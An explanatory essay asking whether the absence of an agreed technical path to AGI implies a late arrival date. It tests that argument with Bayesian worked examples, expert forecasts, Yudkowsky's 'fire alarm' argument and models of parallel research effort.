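# Does the lack of an agreed technical path to general intelligence mean it is further away?

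## The argument that disagreement about methods means a long wait

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level or better. Researchers disagree about how to build one and when it will happen. Many people take the lack of an agreed method as evidence that AGI must be a long way off.

Definitions of AGI vary, and a forecast means little without one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a slightly less demanding definition: a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also separate the date when such a system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, from the later dates when firms use it widely and its effects reach the economy. They point out that a computer scientist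 who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Disputes about methods are mainly relevant to when such a system will first exist.

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. In *My AI Opinions*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Quoting only his median of 2034 leaves out that the middle half of his probability covers eighteen years, eleven of them after the median, and that a quarter of it lies beyond 2045.

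### Language models, scaling and the doubts about them

Most of the money in AI now goes into large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters (hundreds of billions in a large model). Developers have it predict what comes next in text from the internet and digitised books, and adjust the parameters to make the right continuation more probable. They usually then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

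Scaling means improving a model with more computation, data and parameters while the method stays broadly the same. It is appealing because the improvement is regular. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that performance follows a power law, *E* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *E* is the error and *C* is the computation. Doubling *C* then multiplies the error by 2^(−*b*), whatever the starting point. If *b* were 0.05, each doubling would cut the error by about 3.4%. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so it has doubled many times. But *E* measures only error at predicting text. We cannot tell from a scaling law whether a model that predicts text well enough can, with some further training, do nearly all intellectual work.

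A technical path to AGI is a set of methods that would produce AGI if somebody carried them out. It is agreed when most researchers in the field expect it to work. A path can exist without being agreed. For example, the developers of LLMs may already be on one, even though much of the field is convinced that LLMs will not lead to AGI.

Researchers who doubt that scaling is enough have specific complaints. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) illustrates one by comparing how people and machines learn to drive. The article's author needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while the AI system in Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. People learn from little experience and keep learning, but an LLM's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Yann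 LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a different design, which compresses sensory input into an abstract summary and predicts the summary instead of each word or pixel. The aim is a world model, a learned representation of how actions change things, which a machine could use to test a plan before acting on it. Other researchers favour reinforcement learning from raw trial and error, or neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

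### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the inference from this quarrel to a late date looks like this:

1. Researchers do not agree on how to build AGI.
2. A technology is not close until its builders agree on how to build it.
3. Therefore AGI is not close.

Researchers do disagree about the path to general intelligence. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, both LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). Also at Davos, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Fortune (2025) had described much the same split the year before, with company leaders expecting AGI soon and many academics regarding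 such claims as marketing. In April 2026, Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, contrasted OpenAI's estimate with a cognitive scientist's view that AGI is nowhere close.

So the argument depends on the claim that a technology is not close until its builders agree on a method, which we can call the agreement premise. This is a generalisation about how inventions arrive, so AI research alone could not establish it. People who rely on it seldom state it. If it is meant to hold without exception, one machine that worked while experts still disagreed about its design is enough to refute it. If it is a rule of thumb, it can survive some exceptions, but then it supports only the conclusion that AGI is probably not close, and how probable that is depends on the record of other technologies.

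A New York Times article from May 2025, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, came close to stating the premise. It reported that many scientists think nobody will reach AGI without a new idea. That idea "could arrive tomorrow", but "the industry would need years to develop it". Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, said, "The technology we're building today is not sufficient to get there." The article also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought today's methods unlikely to lead to AGI.

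The remark about years of development gives a reason for the agreement premise. If the lead time between agreement on a method and the first success is always long, then a field without agreement today has at least that long to wait. However, the lead time can be zero or negative, when agreement comes only with the success or after it. Guesses about its length for AGI differ enormously, even among people who expect AGI to come from something other than LLMs. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about a hypothetical future AI paradigm, estimates that taking such a paradigm from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would need perhaps 0–30 person-years of research. Its author admits that this belief is unusual. I think most researchers would consider the estimate too low, but the Times's "years" is also a guess.

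Frosst's remark also shows how easily the argument shifts from the existence of a disagreement to one side of it. His claim that current methods are insufficient is much stronger than the claim that researchers disagree about whether they are, and it more readily supports the conclusion that the wait will be long. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of LLMs, put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, compared with 60% from Alexander. Even Marcus's figure left a 10% chance that no shift was necessary, in which case the forecast would not need to include time to develop a new idea.

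The two men also had trouble saying what would count as a shift. Marcus would count a system in which an LLM is only one component, alongside a memory of explicit statements that the system can read and rewrite. But he noted that champions of LLMs might call such a hybrid a descendant of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and say they had been right. So researchers could build AGI and still disagree about whether it had needed a new idea.

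### What "no consensus" can describe

Sometimes nobody has a method they believe in. For example, nobody has a half-built antigravity machine that might work despite the sceptics' doubts, and someone has to think of a way to build one before any other work can start.

A field can also lack consensus because rival groups favor different methods. Early AI research was something like this. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections, while other researchers preferred to write rules by hand. Only one group has to be right for such a field to succeed, and the others may keep disagreeing with it until then.

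Experts can also disagree about methods while most of the effort goes into one that many of them doubt. According to Transformer, hand-written rules had won the field over by 1971. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements. This approach eventually lost, and every LLM now descends from the one it had pushed aside. People who distrust today's dominant method can fairly point to this history.

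The situation in 2026 looks most like this last case, in which people doubt the favoured method. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) estimated that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into scaling, an approach he had long thought unlikely to succeed. The alternatives attract billions. LeCun has left Meta and launched a company, AMI Labs, to work on world models, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that the age of scaling has given way to another "age of research". Hassabis also doubts LLMs, though he leads the company that makes Gemini, one of the best known.

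The fit is imperfect in places. Google DeepMind also works on world models. LLM developers keep adding techniques, so the favoured method in 2026 differs somewhat from the one Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020.

The premise that researchers must first agree on a method is most plausible when nobody has a candidate. Today there is a leading candidate, LLMs, and a full-scale attempt to reach AGI with them is already under way. That attempt could succeed even though some researchers doubt it will. Transformer discusses the alternatives with interest but acknowledges that LLMs may reach AGI before any of them comes to fruition. If the doubters are right, though, the spending on LLMs buys much less progress than it seems to, and the wait depends on how soon somebody finds and develops a replacement.

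### Later, wider, or not soon

"Not close" is vague about how a timeline should change. A forecaster could move the median later, widen the distribution so that both early and late dates gain probability, or rule out near dates altogether. The invented figures below show how much the choice matters. The starting forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2032. The next three periods, also with a 25% chance each, end in 2036, 2042 and 2058, and the probability is spread evenly over the years in each period.

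| Change to the forecast | Chance by 2032 | Even chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2036 | 2042 |
| Every date moves three years later | 10% | 2039 | 2045 |
| Wider, with the same median (quarters end in 2030, 2036 and 2050) | 33% | 2036 | 2050 |
| Nothing before 2032, the rest scaled up | 0% | 2039 | 2046 |

Widening the forecast raises the chance of AGI by 2032, while most people who cite the disagreement have the opposite effect in mind. Moving every date three years later gives the same median as ruling out AGI before 2032, but the two forecasts would have very different implications for a government deciding whether to prepare for the next few years.

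The Times article does not separate these conclusions. Its headline is about near dates, but the text says there is no way of knowing how long the missing idea will take, which is a reason for a wide distribution. If the idea could arrive tomorrow and would then need years of development, the argument strictly rules out general intelligence only for those years. It gives no reason to think 2060 is more likely than 2040.

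Not everyone who doubts that scaling is enough expects a long wait. LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and added that the distribution has a long tail. Marcus, in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, calls himself "at least modestly bullish on AGI" while rejecting LLMs as the way there. Sarma and colleagues attach rough dates to the main positions: the late 2020s to early 2030s for people who think scaling is enough, the mid-2030s to the 2040s for those who expect targeted changes to the design, and the 2050s or later for those who think deep learning itself will hit fundamental limits. The exact decades deserve little weight, because they are sketches of typical positions and, according to the report's own disclosure, language models drafted most of its prose. Still, the two groups of doubters in that scheme are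 at least as far apart as the more optimistic doubters and the believers in scaling.

People who deny that disagreement about methods means a long wait give two different reasons. Some say AGI may not need a new idea, because LLMs could get there with more scale and incremental improvements. Others accept that AGI needs a new idea but say it may come soon, as Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026).

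## What missing agreement shows, by Bayes' rule

Whether missing agreement suggests a long wait depends on how often inventions arrive without it. Suppose a friend is engaged, and you wonder whether the wedding is next month or next year. Most couples send invitations well ahead, and you haven't received one, so next year now looks more likely. But if your friend is the sort of person who would elope, you would get no invitation in either case, so the lack of one is no evidence about the date.

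Bayes' rule puts numbers on this kind of reasoning. It compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses, and the ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

odds of a late date after = odds before × P(no agreement | late date) / P(no agreement | early date)

The vertical bar means "if". A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. Missing agreement favours a late date only if the ratio is above 1, meaning agreement is more likely to be missing when success is far off than when it is near.

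### A worked example

Suppose AGI is either 5 or 30 years away, with even odds. Suppose also that for half of technologies, researchers agree on a method only when the technology first works, or later. For the other half, they agree beforehand, and the wait from agreement to first success follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 years, so short waits are the most common and a few are very long.

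In the technologies where agreement comes only with success, it is certain to be missing today, whichever date is right. In the others, it is missing today only if the wait from agreement to success will be shorter than the time left. The chance that an exponential wait averaging 10 years lasts less than *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10), which is 0.39 for 5 years and 0.95 for 30. Averaging over the two halves gives:

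P(no agreement | 5 years away) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.39 = 0.70

P(no agreement | 30 years away) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.98

The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. Even odds become 1.4 to 1 in favour of the late date, and the near date falls from 50% to about 42%. The result depends heavily on how often agreement comes first:

| How often agreement comes before success | P(no agreement), 5 years away | P(no agreement), 30 years away | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the near date |
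|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Half the time | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 42% |
| Always | 0.39 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 29% |

If half of technologies arrive without earlier agreement, then the chance that agreement is missing is at least one half, however close success is. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 2, and the probability of the near date cannot fall below a third, whatever the lead times in the other half. To rule out the near date, you have to assume that agreement always comes more than five years before success. This strict form of the agreement premise is much stronger than the assumption in the table's last row, where some of the waits are short.

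Some indirect evidence bears on both assumptions. *Foom & Doom 1*, which expects a sudden advance in AI, concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative technologies, with exceptions that include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Their rarity might mean that agreement usually comes first, but a technology can also improve gradually while experts argue about its design. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* counts five years from the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs, to ChatGPT. Developers spent most of that time scaling up, and he expects a new method to go faster because the computing power now exists. The lead time from agreement was shorter than five years, because the field took some time to agree on the transformer after its invention. With an average wait of five years instead of ten, the probability of the near date in the example would fall only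 to 45%.

The same calculation works year by year on real forecasts, which cover many dates. The invented starting forecast from earlier gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2032 and a 50% chance by 2036. Under the middle row's assumptions, weighting each year by the probability that agreement would still be missing today if AGI arrived that year lowers the chance by 2032 to 19%. The median moves about a year and a half later, and the date by which AGI has a 75% chance of arriving moves nearly three years later. If agreement always came first, the chance by 2032 would drop to 9% and the median would move about four years later.

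The lack of an agreed path barely helps us choose between distant dates. The probability of this lack is 0.98 if AGI is 30 years away and almost exactly 1 if it is 100 years away, so someone who expects AGI in 100 years rather than 30 needs another reason.

### When the likelihoods are guesses

The "half" in the example is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for technologies like AGI. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, by Halpern and Pucella, studies what evidence shows when it is unclear which likelihoods apply. The uncertainty is fairly harmless here because the probability of missing agreement changes linearly with the share of technologies in which agreement comes first, so only the average of a forecaster's guesses matters. A forecaster who gives equal odds to agreement always coming first and never coming first also gets 42%. One who won't put odds on the two can say only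 that the answer is between 29% and 50%.

Two people can therefore reasonably give different weight to the same disagreement among researchers. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022), a paper on legal proof, argues that a piece of evidence generally has no likelihood ratio independent of the person weighing it, because the ratio depends on that person's other beliefs. Here, the relevant beliefs are about how inventions come about.

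The observation is also somewhat imprecise. "Most researchers in the field" has no sharp boundary, and researchers who say that a method will not lead to AGI may mean different things by AGI. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) describes a simple discount for incomplete evidence, using the example of a murder trial in which the victim's body is missing. You raise the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which you choose by judgement. With a power of one half, 1.4 becomes 1.18, and the probability of the near date falls only to 46%.

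### Yudkowsky's argument that the view looks the same

The best-known argument for a ratio close to 1 is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), noticed that when heads of AI laboratories wrote that AGI was decades away, a common reason was that they did not know how to build it. He replied that people don't know how to do it fifty years before a success, and still don't two years before. His main examples are Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who by his account were both pessimistic within about three years of succeeding. If people are as likely to say "I don't see how to do the thing" two years before a success as fifty years before, hearing it should not change the forecast.

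Yudkowsky makes a similar point about difficulty, which researchers also cite as a reason to think AGI is far off. Even today's results take months of painstaking work, but companies pay researchers to do things that are barely possible, so the work will feel hard right up until AGI is built. Meanwhile the tools improve. He guessed, partly from informal replies on Twitter, that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years before.

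His other main claim is that the timing of an invention depends on the people who know the most, while most researchers judge it by what they know themselves. In the worked example, suppose the leading group always sees how to succeed an average of 10 years before it does so, but the rest of the field learns of the method in advance only half the time. A member of the leading group who sees no way forward should then lower the probability of the near date to 29%, while an outsider who notices only that the field disagrees should lower it to 42%. Outsiders also can't easily tell who is best informed about AI. Amodei and Hassabis, for example, both run leading companies but disagree with each other.

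The fire alarm in the title differs slightly from agreement on a method. Grace (2021) takes Yudkowsky to mean that no development in AI will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable. Yudkowsky starts from experiments in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. If researchers behave like this, a field could appear undecided for some time after many of its members had privately made up their minds. Yudkowsky predicts no unmistakable sign before "an actual running AGI". If this applies to methods as well as dates, it corresponds to the "never" row of the table.

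### How far the argument goes

Wright and Fermi show that an expert can be pessimistic shortly before success. But the likelihood ratio would be 1 only if pessimism were just as common near success as far from it, and a few examples cannot establish that. Michael Aird uses a likelihood ratio to make the same point in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). People looking for experts' mistakes found four cases, and he argues that they would have been almost as likely to find four if experts were right 99% of the time as if experts were right 1% of the time. Four cases drawn at random would have been much stronger evidence.

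Yudkowsky's account of Fermi also suggests a ratio above 1, at least for insiders. He says that three months before the first nuclear reactor ran, Fermi was no longer pessimistic, because he could see how to build one. So pessimism became less common in the best-informed group as success approached, though most outsiders had no way of knowing. Aird thinks nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI in this respect, since the Manhattan Project was a wartime secret and AI companies work much more openly. But AI companies were more open in 2020 than they are in 2026, when the leading ones keep most details of their training methods secret.

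A commenter whom others in the essay's discussion thread call Sarah objected that the point about the best-informed group was not "probabilistic enough". A laboratory might secretly be far ahead, she argued, but "absence of evidence is (weak) evidence of absence". She added that new research papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she would not expect if the secret work were much more advanced than the published work. The same reasoning applies to agreement on methods. Unless agreement never comes before success, its absence must be some evidence that general intelligence is further away. If the ratio is anywhere near 1.4, she was also right to call such evidence weak.

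Yudkowsky also complained that most confident claims that AGI is far away are not based on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that they were only then starting to build a model. The silence is not strong evidence of that, because someone with a good model would also need time to find the least impressive example. But he was right to ask for specifics, because "We do not know how to build it" is compatible with a wide range of dates. We would learn much more about how long AGI will take from a claim about which abilities are missing and how hard they will be to produce.

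### What the arrival of agreement would show

If missing agreement makes a late date more probable, the arrival of agreement must make an early date more probable. In the worked example, the field would already have agreed with probability 0.30 if AGI were 5 years away, and with probability 0.02 if it were 30 years away. Finding agreement would therefore raise the near date from 50% to 92%. Before looking, the forecaster gives agreement a 16% chance, and the two possible results average out to the starting figure:

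0.16 × 92% + 0.84 × 42% = 50%

The forecaster mostly expected to find no agreement, so finding none lowers the probability only slightly, to 42%, while the surprise of finding agreement would raise it a lot.

To be consistent, anyone who cites the disagreement as a reason for a later date would have to bring their forecast forward if most researchers came to agree next year that LLMs were the path to general intelligence. If they would leave the forecast unchanged because experts have been wrong before, then the disagreement should not have moved it either.

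Researchers had agreed on hand-written rules by 1971, and that approach then failed, so agreement can be mistaken. Suppose that whenever researchers have not agreed on a correct method, there is a 20% chance that they have agreed on one that will fail. Agreement would then raise the probability of the near date to only 67%. Missing agreement would still lower it to 42%, because the possibility of mistaken agreement reduces the chance of finding no agreement by a fifth whether the date is near or far.

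### Counting the disagreement once

The forecast date of an event can move back year after year without anybody making a mistake. In the thread under Yudkowsky's essay, a researcher at MIRI described rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 at the start and still 20 just before the roll that succeeds. He could foresee that the estimate would stay at 20, but could do nothing about it. Another commenter objected that people can learn more about what is coming by studying AI, but not by studying a die. This fairly limits the analogy, but the example still shows that success can come on the next roll even if the expected wait has never shrunk.

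The same disagreement is not new evidence every year. Researchers had no agreed path to AGI in the 1950s and have none now, but those seventy years are not seventy independent observations. Applying the ratio of 1.4 once for each year would wrongly give odds of more than ten billion to one against the near date. If an agreement lasts once the field reaches it, then its absence today implies its absence in every earlier year, so the whole record has the same ratio as today's observation, 1.4. Mistaken agreements that came and went complicate the record, but they do not make each year's disagreement independent of the last.

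Another year without agreement adds a little evidence for the later date, because the near date is closer. A year from now, AGI in the example will be either 4 or 29 years away. If agreement is still missing then, the probability of the near date should fall from 42% to 41%. Applying the ratio a second time would cut it too far, to 34%. If agreement were still missing one year before the near date, the probability of that date would still be 36%.

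A forecaster who adds years to a published forecast because experts disagree may also be counting the disagreement twice. Alexander knew about the dispute over LLMs when he gave his median of 2034, and AI researchers who answer surveys about AGI know about it too, since they are the ones who disagree. They presumably made some allowance for it in their dates. A forecaster who starts from one of those dates should add years for the disagreement only if they think that allowance was too small.

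## Whether pursuing several methods at once delays or speeds success

When researchers disagree about methods, they usually try more than one, and this could bring success sooner. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that having several paths to superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond the human level, makes it more likely that at least one of them leads there. In an article for The Conversation that year, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that several paths should get there eventually, though nobody knew which would be first.

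Not all of Bostrom's paths would produce AGI, and he had little hope for some of them, such as brain implants. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* reproduces a passage in which he says that healthy people could get most of an implant's benefits from an ordinary computer, at far less risk and expense. But his reasoning about having several paths applies equally well to rival methods within AI, such as LLMs, world models and neurosymbolic systems.

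Suppose five groups each pursue a different method, and each method that has not yet succeeded has a 2% chance of succeeding in any year. This 2% is the method's hazard rate, and it gives an average wait of 50 years. The chance that one method is still unsuccessful after *t* years is *e*^(−0.02*t*). If the methods are independent, the chance that all five are still unsuccessful is the fifth power of that, *e*^(−0.1*t*), which is the same as for a single method with a hazard rate of 10%. The hazard rates of independent methods therefore add up, and pursuing all five cuts the average wait for the first success from 50 years to 10. The chance of success within 10 years is 1 − *e*^(−1), or 63%, compared with 18% for any one method alone.

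The chance in this example would still be 63% if each of the five groups thought the other four were wasting their time. But that is only true if the methods fail for unrelated reasons and the fifth method doesn't take people or money from the other four. Both assumptions are doubtful in AI.

### A missing idea that blocks every method

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a common obstacle, meaning that all five methods lack the same idea, and that the average wait for the first success would then be 50 years. The chance of success within 10 years becomes:

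0.7 × 63% + 0.3 × 18% = 50%

The possibility of an obstacle common to all methods moves the date by which success has a 50% chance from 7 years away to 10, and the date by which it has a 90% chance from 23 years away to 56. A forecaster who worries about such an obstacle should therefore add a lot of probability to late dates but move the median only a little. Extra methods don't help much, because the obstacle would block them too. Even with an unlimited number of methods, the chance of success within 10 years would be only 75%.

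If none of the five methods succeeded within 10 years, the probability that they share an obstacle would rise from 30% to 49%, because at least one of five independent methods would probably have succeeded by then.

A plausible obstacle common to several AI methods is learning from little experience, which neither LLMs nor Waymo's driving system can do yet. Learning by pure trial and error also takes a lot of experience. World models might reduce the trial and error needed, but according to Transformer they can currently do this only for fairly short, specific tasks. If nobody finds a way for AI to learn from much less experience, LLMs and several of their rivals could all fall short. Most of these rivals are also deep neural networks, so a fundamental limit on deep learning would affect them all, except perhaps the neurosymbolic systems.

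Rival methods can also benefit from the same advances. Faster chips raise the yearly chance of success for every method that needs a lot of computation. LLMs that write good code could speed up research on the methods that would replace them.

### When divided effort costs time

Bostrom's argument is weaker if the methods compete for the same people and money. To make the case for delay as strong as possible, suppose that exactly one of five methods can work, nobody knows which, and the total effort is fixed. Suppose also that full effort on the right method would succeed after 10 years on average, and that the hazard rate is proportional to effort. If the field divides its effort evenly, the right method has a hazard rate of 2% a year, and the chance of success within 20 years is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%.

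If everyone worked on one method, the chance of success would be 86% if it was the right one and zero otherwise. Working on one method therefore beats the even split's 33% only when the chosen method has more than about a 38% chance of being right (33 divided by 86). A random choice would be right 20% of the time, giving only a 17% chance of success.

The threshold depends on how far ahead you look:

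| Time allowed | Chance of success, even split | Chance of success, everything on the right method | How likely the choice must be right to beat the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 39% | 24% |
| 10 years | 18% | 63% | 29% |
| 20 years | 33% | 86% | 38% |
| 50 years | 63% | 99% | 64% |

For someone who wants AGI within five years, a weak hunch is enough to justify putting all effort into one method. Over 50 years, splitting effort evenly across methods has time to work, so the field would have to be fairly sure of its choice to justify concentrating on one. Concentrating on a good but uncertain favourite therefore makes both early success and a very long wait more likely.

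These figures assume that the field never changes course. Suppose instead that the favourite has a 40% chance of being right, and that the field works only on the favourite for 10 years and then, if it has not succeeded, divides its effort equally among the other four methods. The chance of success within 20 years is 39%, compared with 35% for staying with the favourite throughout and 33% for the even split. Concentrating on one method is much less harmful if researchers are willing to give it up when it is failing.

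The figures also assume that doubling the effort doubles the hazard rate. That may be wrong, because the tenth team on a problem often repeats what the other nine have tried. If the hazard rate grew with the square root of effort, a fifth of the effort would give 45% of the full rate. The even split would then have a 59% chance of success within 20 years, and the threshold would rise from 38% to 68%.

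### How many methods are worth paying for

Economists took up this problem during the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many rival designs to develop. Nelson (1959) modelled the decision for RAND in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. The memorandum recommends parallel projects most clearly when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, it is very uncertain which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. A longer summary of the memorandum adds that the early stages must be able to remove much of the uncertainty. It may sometimes be worth developing several systems completely before choosing one. The Manhattan Project came close to this by building plants for several ways of producing bomb material.

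AGI would be a large advance, and researchers are unsure how to get there. A small experiment with a new kind of network costs very little compared with training a leading LLM, but it may not remove much of that uncertainty. Many of the abilities that make LLMs useful appeared only after developers had made them very large, so a small test of a rival method could make it look better or worse than it would be at full scale.

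Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Both conditions seem to hold for AGI. He also found that combining parallel and successive attempts gives higher profits, though sometimes only slightly.

Such models are hard to test on real research because most projects happen only once. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) instead used data from TopCoder, a platform that holds regular programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and an automatic system scored each solution for speed and correctness. TopCoder divided the entrants, typically several hundred, into virtual rooms of up to 20, and people competed mainly against the others in their room. Nearly all the rooms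 had between 15 and 20 competitors, and the number varied partly because some people registered but didn't turn up. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, while adjusting for the contestants' skill. The data covered 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of a room and a problem.

Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical 283. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to weaker incentives, since each person had less chance of winning. The best score fell by only 0.9 points per added competitor, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The best score is more relevant to AGI because only one method has to succeed.

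The effect of additional competitors on the best score depended on the kind of problem. About half of the problems each drew on a single area of knowledge, such as geometry, and had a fairly standard approach. On these, each additional competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several areas, where it was less clear what to try, each additional competitor raised the best score by about 2.2 points. One contestant said of such a problem that "almost everybody solved it differently".

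This supports Bostrom's side, but only modestly. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would raise the best score on the harder-to-plan problems by about 11 points, or 3–4%. The contests also don't measure how much is lost by dividing a fixed effort among approaches, because each additional contestant added effort without taking anyone away from another approach.

### Why researchers crowd onto one method

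A field can put too many people on one method even if each of them is making a sensible choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everybody agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use it, and they still have not found the structure.

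In one version of his model, *n* workers give a method a chance of success equal to *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance the method would have with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to additional ones. If the field has *N* workers and at most one of the two methods can succeed, the best number to put on the more promising method is:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

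Suppose *p* is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and *k* is 0.05 for both. With 100 chemists, the chance of finding the structure is highest, at 83%, when 57 use crystallography and 43 build models. If all 100 used crystallography, the chance would be only 60%. With 10 chemists, though, all of them should use crystallography. Each chemist who joins a method adds less than the one before, but the tenth on crystallography still adds more than the first on model-building would. A large field therefore has more reason than a small one to divide its people among methods.

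Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until they have a critical mass of workers. If methods need the entire workforce to reach their full potential, everyone should join the better one. Scaling LLMs is somewhat like this. A company with a tenth of the money cannot train a leading model by taking ten times as long, because by then its rivals will have moved on and its chips will be out of date.

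According to Michael Weisberg's research page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he and Ryan Muldoon criticised Kitcher's model because it behaves quite differently when two of its assumptions are slightly weakened. Kitcher's formula is also hard to apply to AI because nobody knows *p* or *k* for LLMs or their rivals.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists trying to learn which of two methods works better. One method succeeds in 50% of attempts and the other in 49.9%. Each scientist starts with random opinions about both. In every round, each scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update their opinions based on their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether the whole group had settled on the better method.

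Groups in which every scientist saw everyone else's results did worse than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw the results of only two others. This is because a method produces evidence only while somebody is using it. If the better method has an unlucky run and everyone hears about it, they may all drop it and never discover that the results were bad luck.

Zollman then gave the scientists very strong initial opinions, and the ranking reversed. Stubborn scientists did best when they shared everything. Those who saw few results often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a field needs diversity that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

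*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that the advantage of sharing less depends on the settings of the simulation. Zollman's two methods differ in success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, which makes the better one unusually hard to identify. The benefit of temporary diversity has appeared more consistently across different models.

Zollman's real-world example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Hardly anyone seriously pursued a bacterial cause for over 20 years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that bacteria cause most ulcers. Palmer may deserve only part of the blame, because the medical literature of the preceding decade suggests that researchers had already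 lost interest in bacteria. The field agreed on a wrong explanation and took decades to discover the error because so few people were working on the alternative.

### Where the effort goes in 2026

AI researchers disagree about methods, but effort is far from evenly divided among them. Marcus put the figure for scaling at about half a trillion dollars, while the new laboratories working on alternatives have attracted billions. Even $10 billion would be 2% of his figure. According to Transformer, most of the new laboratories are pursuing world models or reinforcement learning, and at least one will not say what it is doing.

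The spending figures probably exaggerate how one-sided the research is. Much of the money for LLMs pays for chips and data centres, which can also run other kinds of neural network. Several companies are paying for similar work on LLMs, so some of the spending is duplication. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which competing firms can duplicate more research than uncertainty justifies. The large companies also do some work on alternatives. Google DeepMind works on world models, and Meta developed V-JEPA 2, a version of LeCun's design. A robot that used V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had not seen before.

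Still, disagreement probably isn't holding LLMs back. They already have most of the money, and converting every doubter would add little. The disagreement delays AGI very little if LLMs can lead to it, and if they can't, the field has put too little effort into other methods.

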